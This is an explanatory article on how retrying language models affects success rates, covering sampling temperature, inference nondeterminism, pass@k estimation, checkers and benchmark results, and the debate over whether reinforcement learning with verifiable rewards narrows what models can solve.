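# Repeated attempts by language models: how many retries help and when they stop helping

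## What counts as a retry and what it can improve

A language model can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so a user who gets a wrong answer can try again. Software developers build retries into coding assistants, and researchers who test models often allow several attempts at each problem. How much retrying helps depends on the model, the problem, and what people mean by "retrying" and "helping", since each word can refer to several things.

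An attempt is one complete try at a task. For a plain question, it is one answer. For an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, it is the whole run from start to submission. When Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model fix reported faults in real software for *Large Language Monkeys*, they counted its entire exchange with its editing tools as one attempt. An agent may run tests, read an error message and change its code a dozen times within one attempt. A retry begins only after the agent has submitted something.

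### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks one by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. The probabilities for later tokens depend on the tokens already picked, so one different pick near the start can change the rest of the answer.

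A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities, while a temperature near zero comes close to always choosing the most likely token (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at *T* = 1, they have probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at *T* = 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at *T* = 2.

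A higher temperature makes whole answers more varied, as well as single tokens. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), models proposed travel destinations for six combinations of departure airport and traveller profile, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the options, rose with temperature in all six combinations, and the number of different destinations rose in most of them. Variety does not make an answer more likely to be right, because a higher temperature moves probability towards less likely tokens, and many of those are mistakes.

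At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. An independent retry, which starts over from the original prompt without including earlier attempts, is then nearly useless because it returns essentially the same answer. Yuvraj Verma (2026) encountered this while setting up a code repair experiment for *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Under greedy decoding, the model returned the same program, byte for byte, on every retry, so Verma switched the retries to a temperature of 0.8.

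I say "essentially" because of rounding. Horace He and Thinking Machines (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, asked one model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Computers round every sum, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. When He and Thinking Machines kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The type and number of processors matter for the same reason, and *Understanding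 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that computing with more digits almost removes the variation.

A retry that changes the text often leaves the result the same. Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured changes in both text and accuracy on school mathematics problems with greedy decoding. Reruns on an unchanged setup altered the text for under 1% of prompts. Turning on prefix caching, a speed-up that reuses computation when prompts share an opening, altered the text for 34% to 47% of prompts, depending on the model. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, although between 1% and 2% of the answers went from right to wrong and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right. Rounding differences therefore occasionally correct a wrong answer, but far too rarely to rely on.

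Users cannot choose the temperature for some of the newest commercial models, so the provider's settings determine how much retries vary. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model reasons before it answers, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out, and some values produce an error.

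### Independent retries and follow-up retries

Suppose a traveller wants a spreadsheet formula for the last permitted day of a 90-day stay. The arrival date is in cell A2, and the day of arrival counts as day one. The right formula is =A2+89, but the model returns =A2+90, which is a day late.

The traveller can open a new conversation and send the same request, which is an independent retry. Each independent retry draws from the same probabilities, so its chance of success stays the same however many attempts have already failed. This chance is the problem's single-attempt success rate, or *p*.

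The traveller can instead stay in the conversation and make a follow-up retry, in which the model can see its earlier answer. The traveller's message may say only "that is wrong, try again", or it may include a test result, such as that the formula gives 12 June for an arrival on 14 March when the last permitted day is 11 June. Even the bare complaint contains a little information, because it rules out the previous answer. If several follow-up retries fail, the traveller can make a fresh start by clearing the conversation and returning to the original request.

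Yuvraj Verma set these options side by side on short programming tasks. After a failed program, the model got one of four prompts:

- the original prompt with nothing added;
- the original prompt, the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect;
- the original prompt, the failed program and the test output, with the failing input, the expected value and the value that the program produced;
- the same test output, with an instruction to diagnose the fault in prose before rewriting the program.

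The bare notice serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. It separates the effect of seeing the old program from the effect of seeing the test results. Many evaluations of code repair compare it only with not retrying. That comparison cannot isolate either effect, because any second attempt is another chance to succeed.

A model that sees its earlier answer tends to stick to it, so follow-up retries can't be assumed to be independent draws. In Verma's experiment, models that saw their own failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they retried from the original prompt alone. These models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the percentages may not carry over to stronger ones.

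### Three meanings of "does retrying help?"

Suppose the traveller sends the original request in three separate conversations and gets =A2+90, =A2+89 and =A2+90. Whether retrying helped depends on what we ask about these results.

The middle attempt succeeds, which is enough if only one attempt has to. The usual measure for this case is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over problems.

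Whether the returned answer is right depends on how the traveller picks a formula. Keeping the first formula or the most frequent one gives a wrong date. The traveller can find the right one by trying each formula on a date with a known answer.

Pass^k measures whether the answer is right every time. It is the chance, again averaged over problems, that all *k* attempts succeed. In this example the answer was not always right, and a travel website that sent the request afresh for each customer would have given two out of three customers a date that is a day late.

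If the three answers had been =A2+89, =A2+89 and =A2+90, the most frequent formula would have been right, but the website would still have misled one customer in three.

If every attempt is right, the answer the user keeps is right, and if the kept answer is right, at least one attempt succeeded. Neither implication holds in reverse. Adding attempts never lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, because a new attempt can't undo an earlier success, and it never raises the chance that all of them succeed. The gap between these two chances can therefore only stay the same or grow. The effect on the kept answer depends on how it is chosen, and a poor method can miss every correct answer that the extra attempts produce.

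Brown and colleagues distinguish between finding a correct answer and choosing it, which they call "coverage" and "precision". Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and precision is how often someone can identify the correct attempts among all those made. They did not study consistency, which matters most of the three to anyone running the same task thousands of times without a person reviewing the results.

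### Checkers

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects an answer. With a good checker, the user can retry until it accepts an answer, so finding a correct answer is almost the same as returning one. Much of the disagreement about whether retries are worthwhile arises because people have different kinds of checker in mind.

The strictest kind of automatic check is a proof checker, such as the one for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can verify every step. It rejects invalid proofs no matter how many attempts the model makes. However, it cannot detect whether the formal statement differs from the question somebody meant to ask.

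A test suite is weaker because it compares a program's results with expected ones only on inputs that somebody chose. Another wrong formula for the traveller, =EDATE(A2,3), adds three calendar months. For an arrival on 1 February 2026 it gives 1 May, which happens to be correct, but for an arrival on 14 March it gives 14 June, which is three days late. If the traveller tried only the February date, the formula would be a false pass, meaning a wrong answer that a checker accepts.

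Test suites can also reject correct code. Brown and colleagues looked at 122 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks that comes with solutions known to be correct. For 35 of the problems, the tests rejected at least one of those solutions. Some tasks allowed several correct outputs but the tests accepted only one, and some tests used inputs that the task description ruled out. In SWE-bench Lite, the set of real software faults that the agent worked on, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. Two of the faults involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that didn't sort its output would pass on some runs and fail on others. Because the results of such tests vary, a retry can succeed even when the new code is no better than the old.

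Many tasks, such as arithmetic word problems and most requests for advice, have no checker. Researchers testing a model on word problems have an answer key, so they can report how often at least one attempt matched it. Users have no key, so they would get that success rate only if they could always pick out a correct attempt when there was one. Instead, they have to rely on another method, such as taking the most frequent answer or asking a second model for its opinion.

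### A set of 100 problems

The effect of retries also depends on a test's difficulty spread, which is how *p* varies across its problems. As an illustration, an invented test has 100 problems in four groups, and every problem within a group has the same *p*.

| Number of problems | Single-attempt success rate (*p*) | Average number solved in one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 9 |
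| 20 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With one attempt at each problem, the model solves 36 + 9 + 0.4 + 0 = 45.4 problems on average, so its single-attempt score is 45.4%. It would get the same average score on a test of 100 problems that each had *p* = 0.454, so anyone reporting the score also has to state the make-up of the test.

Success rates on real tests vary across problems in a similar way. Brown and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt each of 128 school mathematics problems 10,000 times. On 84 of the problems, more than 75% of the attempts were correct. The success rate was between 25% and 75% on another 29, between 10% and 25% on 10, and at most 10% on the last 5. The invented test is much harder for its model than these problems were for Llama.

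The group with *p* = 0 is a simplification. A model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually produce a correct answer to any problem, so the 10 problems stand for those that no practical number of attempts would solve. Repeated failure can also come from an error in the answer key rather than from the model. In the same experiments, a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, matched the answer key at least once in 10,000 attempts on all but one of the 128 problems, and the answer key for that one was wrong.

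## The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and pass@k is the average of this chance over the problems in a test.

The averaging has to come after the formula is applied to each problem. On the invented test of 100 problems, the model's single-attempt score was 45.4%. Putting 0.454 into the formula would predict that ten attempts solve 99.8% of the problems. Applying the formula to each group of problems and then averaging gives 72.8%, because ten attempts solve few of the 30 problems where *p* is 0.02 or 0.

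### Estimating pass@k

Testers never know *p* exactly, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The simplest way is to make *k* attempts at each problem and count the problems solved at least once. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports such a count for an agent that operates a computer. Of 29 software tasks involving games, the agent solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. The order of independent attempts is arbitrary, and a different order could have changed how much the second attempt appeared to add (six tasks) compared with the third (one task).

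Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out that simple counts can vary a lot from one set of attempts to the next. Their remedy is to make more attempts than *k* and use all of them. Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them succeed. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* of the attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those picks contain only failures. The estimate for the problem is the share of picks that contain at least one success:

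1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If there are fewer than *k* failures, every pick contains a success and the estimate is 1.

For example, if two of ten attempts succeed and *k* is 3, there are 120 ways to pick three attempts and 56 ways to pick three of the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.533. Putting the observed success rate of 2/10 straight into the first formula instead gives a lower estimate of 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488.

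The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any particular pick of *k* independent attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The estimator averages over all the picks, and since each pick has the same expected value, so does the average. Chen and colleagues derive this algebraically by summing over every possible number of successes.

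The shortcut comes out too low on average. For example, if *p* is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two attempts give no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.75. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.625. It is lower because it samples attempts with replacement, so it can pick the same failure twice. The error shrinks as *n* grows, so a tester who used the shortcut could make a model look better just by running it more often. Chen and colleagues found that some error remained even when *n* was more than five times *k*.

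*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states that the estimator should be used only when the attempts are independent and come from the same fixed system. Follow-up retries break the first condition, and changing the prompt halfway through breaks the second. Even when both hold, the estimate for a single problem can be very rough, so the estimator is mainly useful for averages over many problems. With exactly one success in *n* attempts, the pass@*k* estimate is *k*/*n*, so one success in 200 attempts gives an estimated pass@100 of 0.5. If that one attempt had failed, the estimate would have been 0.

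Chen and colleagues applied the estimator to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, using 200 attempts at each of 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Its success rate on one problem was about 0.005, and at that rate 100 attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program.

The best temperature for a smaller version of Codex was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied. Each one is then less likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of 100 is right goes up.

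### Ten thousand attempts

Brown and colleagues took the method much further in 2024, and most later work on repeated attempts starts from their study. They used five sets of problems: GSM8K (school-level mathematics questions with short answers), MATH (harder short-answer questions), MiniF2F-MATH (proofs in Lean), and CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite (programming tasks). Two Llama models made 10,000 attempts at every problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, where every attempt is a long agent run. The researchers also ran smaller models on MATH and CodeContests.

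| Problems | Model | Attempts per problem | Solved with one attempt | Solved with all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| CodeContests | Eight Pythia models | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did better than the Llama and DeepSeek models on all five sets when each model had one attempt, but all three overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score with enough retries. On SWE-bench Lite, 56% was also well above the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%. However, this compares 250 attempts with one, and the inconsistent test suites described earlier favour whoever makes the most attempts.

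The Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, never solved a CodeContests problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that their training included too little code. Even 10,000 retries don't help if the success rate is low enough. On MATH, one of the smallest Pythia models solved about one problem in 370 on its first attempt, but with repeated attempts it matched the answer key on more than half of the problems. As discussed below, that result is less impressive than it looks.

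Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for each model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for a total of $10.80. This was more problems for less money than one attempt per problem with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0% for $39, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7% for $51. These totals exclude the cost of finding a correct attempt among the five. That cost is small when a test suite already exists, but without one somebody may have to read five patches.

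Whether a small model with many attempts beats a larger model with fewer depends on the task. When Brown and colleagues held total computation fixed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

### Newer models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, testing agents on terminal tasks such as configuring a server or processing data by typing commands. They compared small models that can run on a consumer device with GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, and gave each model 32 attempts.

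On a set of 100 tasks called TBLite, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rose from 55.1% with one attempt to 84.0% with 32 for the small model Tmax-9B, and from 72.8% to 92.0% for GLM-5.2. The gap between them shrank from 17.7 percentage points to 8.0. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B rose from 31.5% to 61.8%, about what GLM-5.2 achieved with one attempt (62.3%). More attempts did not help on some tasks. On one Terminal-Bench task, another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed every attempt, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32.

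Simple arithmetic makes it easier to see when retries help. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight reasoning models add and multiply numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7. Each combination of model, base, operation and length had 50 problems, with 32 attempts at each. In 235 of the 320 combinations, including all those for base 10 addition, 32 attempts were enough to solve every problem. Base 7 multiplication was the hardest, with 40% of the problems unsolved on average.

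The largest gains came where the single-attempt score was between about 0.05 and 0.35. By the formula, going from one attempt to 32 on a single problem raises the chance of success by (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)³². This gain is 0.27 when *p* is 0.01, peaks at 0.87 near *p* = 0.1, and falls to 0.65 when *p* is 0.35. The gain is smaller at both extremes because easy problems leave little room for improvement and very hard ones need more than 32 attempts.

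Retries do not always raise a low single-attempt score by much. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.08 on three-digit addition in base 7 with one attempt and 0.98 with 32. On base 7 multiplication with seven or more digits, it scored zero with both one attempt and 32. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on 50 six-digit multiplication problems in base 7 rose from 0.14 with one attempt to 0.84 with 32. If the problems had all been equally hard, the model would have solved more than 99% of them within 32 attempts.

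Retries help less when a task has several parts that must all be right in the same attempt. Suppose a task has two independent parts and the model gets each one right half the time. The chance that four attempts include a correct answer to each part, possibly in different attempts, is (1 − 0.5⁴)², or 0.88. The chance that at least one of the four attempts gets both parts right is only 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68. Liu and colleagues tested pairs of unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model in their comparison, answered both correctly 19.6% of the time with one attempt and 38.4% with 128. Sampling settings differed between the one-attempt and 128-attempt tests, so the size of the increase is approximate.

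Published curves for the strongest commercial models tend to cover few attempts because each attempt costs more. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 security tasks. In each task, the agent has to find and repair vulnerabilities planted in a real software project, without hints. An attempt passes if the repaired software blocks the prepared attacks and still works. The table shows four of the eleven agents. Its last column is the average cost of an attempt multiplied by four.

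| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved with four attempts | Cost of one attempt | Cost of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $7.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 | $15.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 | $2.32 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar single-attempt scores, but retries add 12.1 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. It solved 138 tasks on all four attempts and 44 on only some, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 132 on all four and 66 on only some. Retries can only help on tasks where the results are mixed or every attempt so far has failed, so a consistent model has less to gain.

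The earlier price comparison also still holds. Four attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved more tasks than one attempt with Claude Opus 5.5, at less than a tenth of the cost. This assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. The benchmark has hidden tests to check this, but a company looking for unknown vulnerabilities in its own software does not.

Switching models can also help. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 of the tasks within four attempts, and together they solved 226. That total took twelve attempts per task, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not run any single agent twelve times for comparison. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 failed all four attempts on 17 tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved at least once, so the tasks that are hard for one model are not all hard for the other.

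For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath, its test of very hard math problems, 32 times. It then picked ten of the problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran the model another 100 times on each, but none of those attempts succeeded.

Later models solved some problems that every earlier model had failed to solve. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro. One run of that model raised the total to 17, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The total had reached 20 by the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Retries also helped. GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the Tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs, and one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. OpenAI has since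 released stronger models, so these totals are out of date.

### Does one success show ability?

It is tempting to read a high pass@k as a list of the problems a model is able to solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, adopted this reading explicitly. If any of the *k* attempts is correct, they count the problem as within the model's potential scope. The inference needs three premises:

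- The checker accepts only correct answers.
- The model found the answer by solving the problem, and not by guessing or taking a shortcut.
- The number of attempts is small enough that blind chance would hardly ever succeed.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a model can succeed by chance or by guessing. Solving a problem by chance alone would take an astronomical number of attempts, far more than the 128 or 1,024 they considered. They consider guessing a serious risk in mathematics, where wrong reasoning can lead to the right number, and a negligible one in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test.

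None of this matters to someone who only wants the answer and has a good checker. A proof that Lean accepts on the 9,000th attempt is as valid as one it accepts on the first. The model's ability matters when people use pass@k to judge how the model will do on other problems, or what it has learned from a training method.

A model can genuinely solve a problem without showing much of the ability that the test is meant to measure. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, but in a preliminary analysis Epoch AI concluded that the model had probably found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

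Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested the guessing explanation directly in *Keep Guessing?*. Answers to mathematics questions are often small whole numbers, and some recur often. They listed the answers in the MATH training set from most to least common and used the top *k* as guesses for every question, without reading the questions. They compared these guesses with the attempts Brown and colleagues had collected on the same 128 problems.

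A list of 1,000 blind guesses included the right answer for 73% of the problems, a higher share than any Pythia model reached. Pythia-160M reached only 57%, even with 10,000 attempts.

The stronger models beat the list. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 attempts, but ten attempts from the model followed by 990 guesses from the list reached 91%, so most of the model's advantage over guessing came from its first ten attempts. On a set of factual questions, blind guessing eventually overtook even Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's larger models.

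Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the correct answer, and nine of them had faulty reasoning. In one problem, two cyclists start 13 miles apart and ride towards each other. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four-fifths of Mike's speed, so he covers 1.6 times Mike's distance. If Mike rides *x* miles, then 1.6*x* + *x* = 13 and *x* is 5. Pythia gave Josh's distance as 10 miles and Mike's as 4*x*, set the two equal, and answered that *x* was 5, although that equation gives 2.5.

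The list has one advantage over a model: its guesses are all different, whereas a model's 1,000 attempts may contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct answers. A model could therefore have lower coverage than the list even if it solves some of the problems by correct reasoning. Even so, the comparison weakens the case for using pass@k at large *k* to measure mathematical ability when the answers are short. It has little effect on the results for Lean proofs and programming, because no list of common answers would contain a working patch for a particular fault.

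### The dispute over reinforcement learning

It became more important to understand what pass@k measures when researchers began using it to judge reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training method, a model makes several attempts at each problem, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. The method has greatly raised single-attempt scores on mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

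Yue and colleagues compared base models, which had not had this training, with the same models after it. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. They found the same pattern on programming problems and questions about images.

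For example, suppose a base model has success rates of 0.3 and 0.02 on two problems, and training changes them to 0.8 and 0. The average single-attempt score rises from 0.16 to 0.40. But with 200 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, so its pass@200 is 0.99, while the trained model never solves the second and scores 0.5.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training of this kind adds no fundamentally new reasoning, partly because the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved on one competition test. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@k above the base model's at every *k* they tested.

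Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) answered with a version of the guessing objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argued that if base models often reach the right answer by bad reasoning, many attempts will give them credit for problems they cannot solve. They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and so is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The estimator stays the same, except that *c* becomes the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

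The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead through 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2025 questions are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

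There was too much reasoning to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged it. Wen and colleagues had the model judge each solution several times, and the AIME gap remained whether they required one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But a model can repeat the same mistake each time it judges a solution. If it regularly mistook untidy reasoning for wrong reasoning, it would penalise base models, which tend to write less tidily.

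Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the reasoning themselves. Among the GSM8K questions that each model rarely got right, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the hardest AIME questions, the counts were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that base models' successes after many attempts aren't all luck. Guessing also doesn't easily explain why the same reversal appeared in programming.

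### Newer evidence on the reversal

Both sides had assumed that the curves really cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tests whether the data support this. Estimates for neighbouring values of *k* come from the same attempts, so they rise and fall together, and a chance dip can look like a steady trend. Yang's test therefore requires clear evidence, on the same problems, that the trained model is ahead at some small *k* and behind at some larger one.

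Only one of nine publicly available trained models met the standard for a reversal, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models at once. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used as main examples. All four curves visibly crossed, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance. Those three reversals may still be real, because the tests were often too small to detect a slight one. For one of the other models, Yang calculated that 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would reveal a real late loss only 21% of the time.

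The limit on answer length also mattered, because an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong and base models write more rambling answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base version of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and the two versions' curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens the curves appeared to cross, but without statistical support. At 32,000 they clearly crossed. The same two models could therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on the length limit.

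Yang then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model. DeepScaleR-1.5B was 7.6 points ahead with one attempt and 2.0 points behind with 128, and the base model overtook it somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss, and one of them stayed ahead throughout.

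The losses came from a small number of problems. On each of two AIME questions, the base model had succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first question in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Across the test, 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve were likewise no longer solved after training, and the trained model gave the same wrong answer to them over and over. Showing it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution rarely helped. Most other hard problems became easier. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, which is that training uses only a few attempts at each problem and so can commit the model to the wrong approach on a borderline problem.

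This result contradicts the simplest account of Yue and colleagues' curves, that training makes hard problems harder across the board. But the reversal is not always an artefact. Yang also trained four small models by reinforcement learning and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model trained on example solutions stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts, similar to the result for distillation in the earlier study.

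A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@k falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, the single-attempt score on two mathematics tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

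Their explanation is that most of the training is on problems the model can already solve if given enough attempts. If a model succeeds in one attempt in eight, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

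The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because some of the gains and losses will be due to chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.002 has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, and a second batch of 256 could easily solve it without any training. The experiment with training only on unsolved problems is more persuasive because the overall score rose.

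Other papers still hold the original view. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that this kind of training does not expand what a model can do, after a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 0.667 to 0.633 with 64. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be one problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues from theory that every gain with one attempt brings a loss with many. If so, the loss can be too small to matter at realistic numbers of attempts, since one of Yang's 7-billion-parameter models was still ahead after 128.

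On terminal tasks, the reversal may matter little in practice. Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, led the original model by 13 points on TBLite with one attempt. Suvarna and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B was ahead after 32 attempts, by 85.0% to 84.0%, a difference of one task in 100. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B was still 5.6 points ahead after 32 attempts. For someone who plans to make only a few attempts, the trained model is the better choice in all of these comparisons.

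## Why each further attempt adds less

If a model has a fixed probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. When *p* is 0.3, this chance is 0.7 after one attempt, 0.49 after two, 0.028 after ten and 0.0008 after twenty. A fixed number of extra attempts halves it, no matter how many came before. That number is about two when *p* is 0.3 and about 34 when *p* is 0.02.

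Even on one problem, each later attempt adds less to the overall chance of success, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. If *p* is 0.3, the first attempt adds 0.3, the second 0.21 and the tenth 0.012. But the next-attempt chance, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, is still 0.3 on this problem after nine failures. Across a whole test, the next-attempt chance falls, so pass@k curves flatten much more than the formula for one problem would suggest.

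### Fast on each problem, slow on average

Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves fitted the formula pass@k ≈ exp(−*c* · *k*⁻ᵃ), where *c* and *a* are positive constants for a given model and test. Under this formula, the negative logarithm of pass@k follows a power law, *c* · *k*⁻ᵃ. When pass@k is close to 1, the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, follows roughly the same power law because it nearly equals the negative logarithm. At a pass@k of 0.95, for example, the failure rate is 0.050 and the negative logarithm is 0.051.

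A power law falls far more slowly than an exponential. If *a* is 0.3, going from one attempt to ten halves the quantity, and going from ten to 100 halves it again. On a single problem with *p* = 0.3, the chance of failure falls exponentially, reaching 2.8% after ten attempts.

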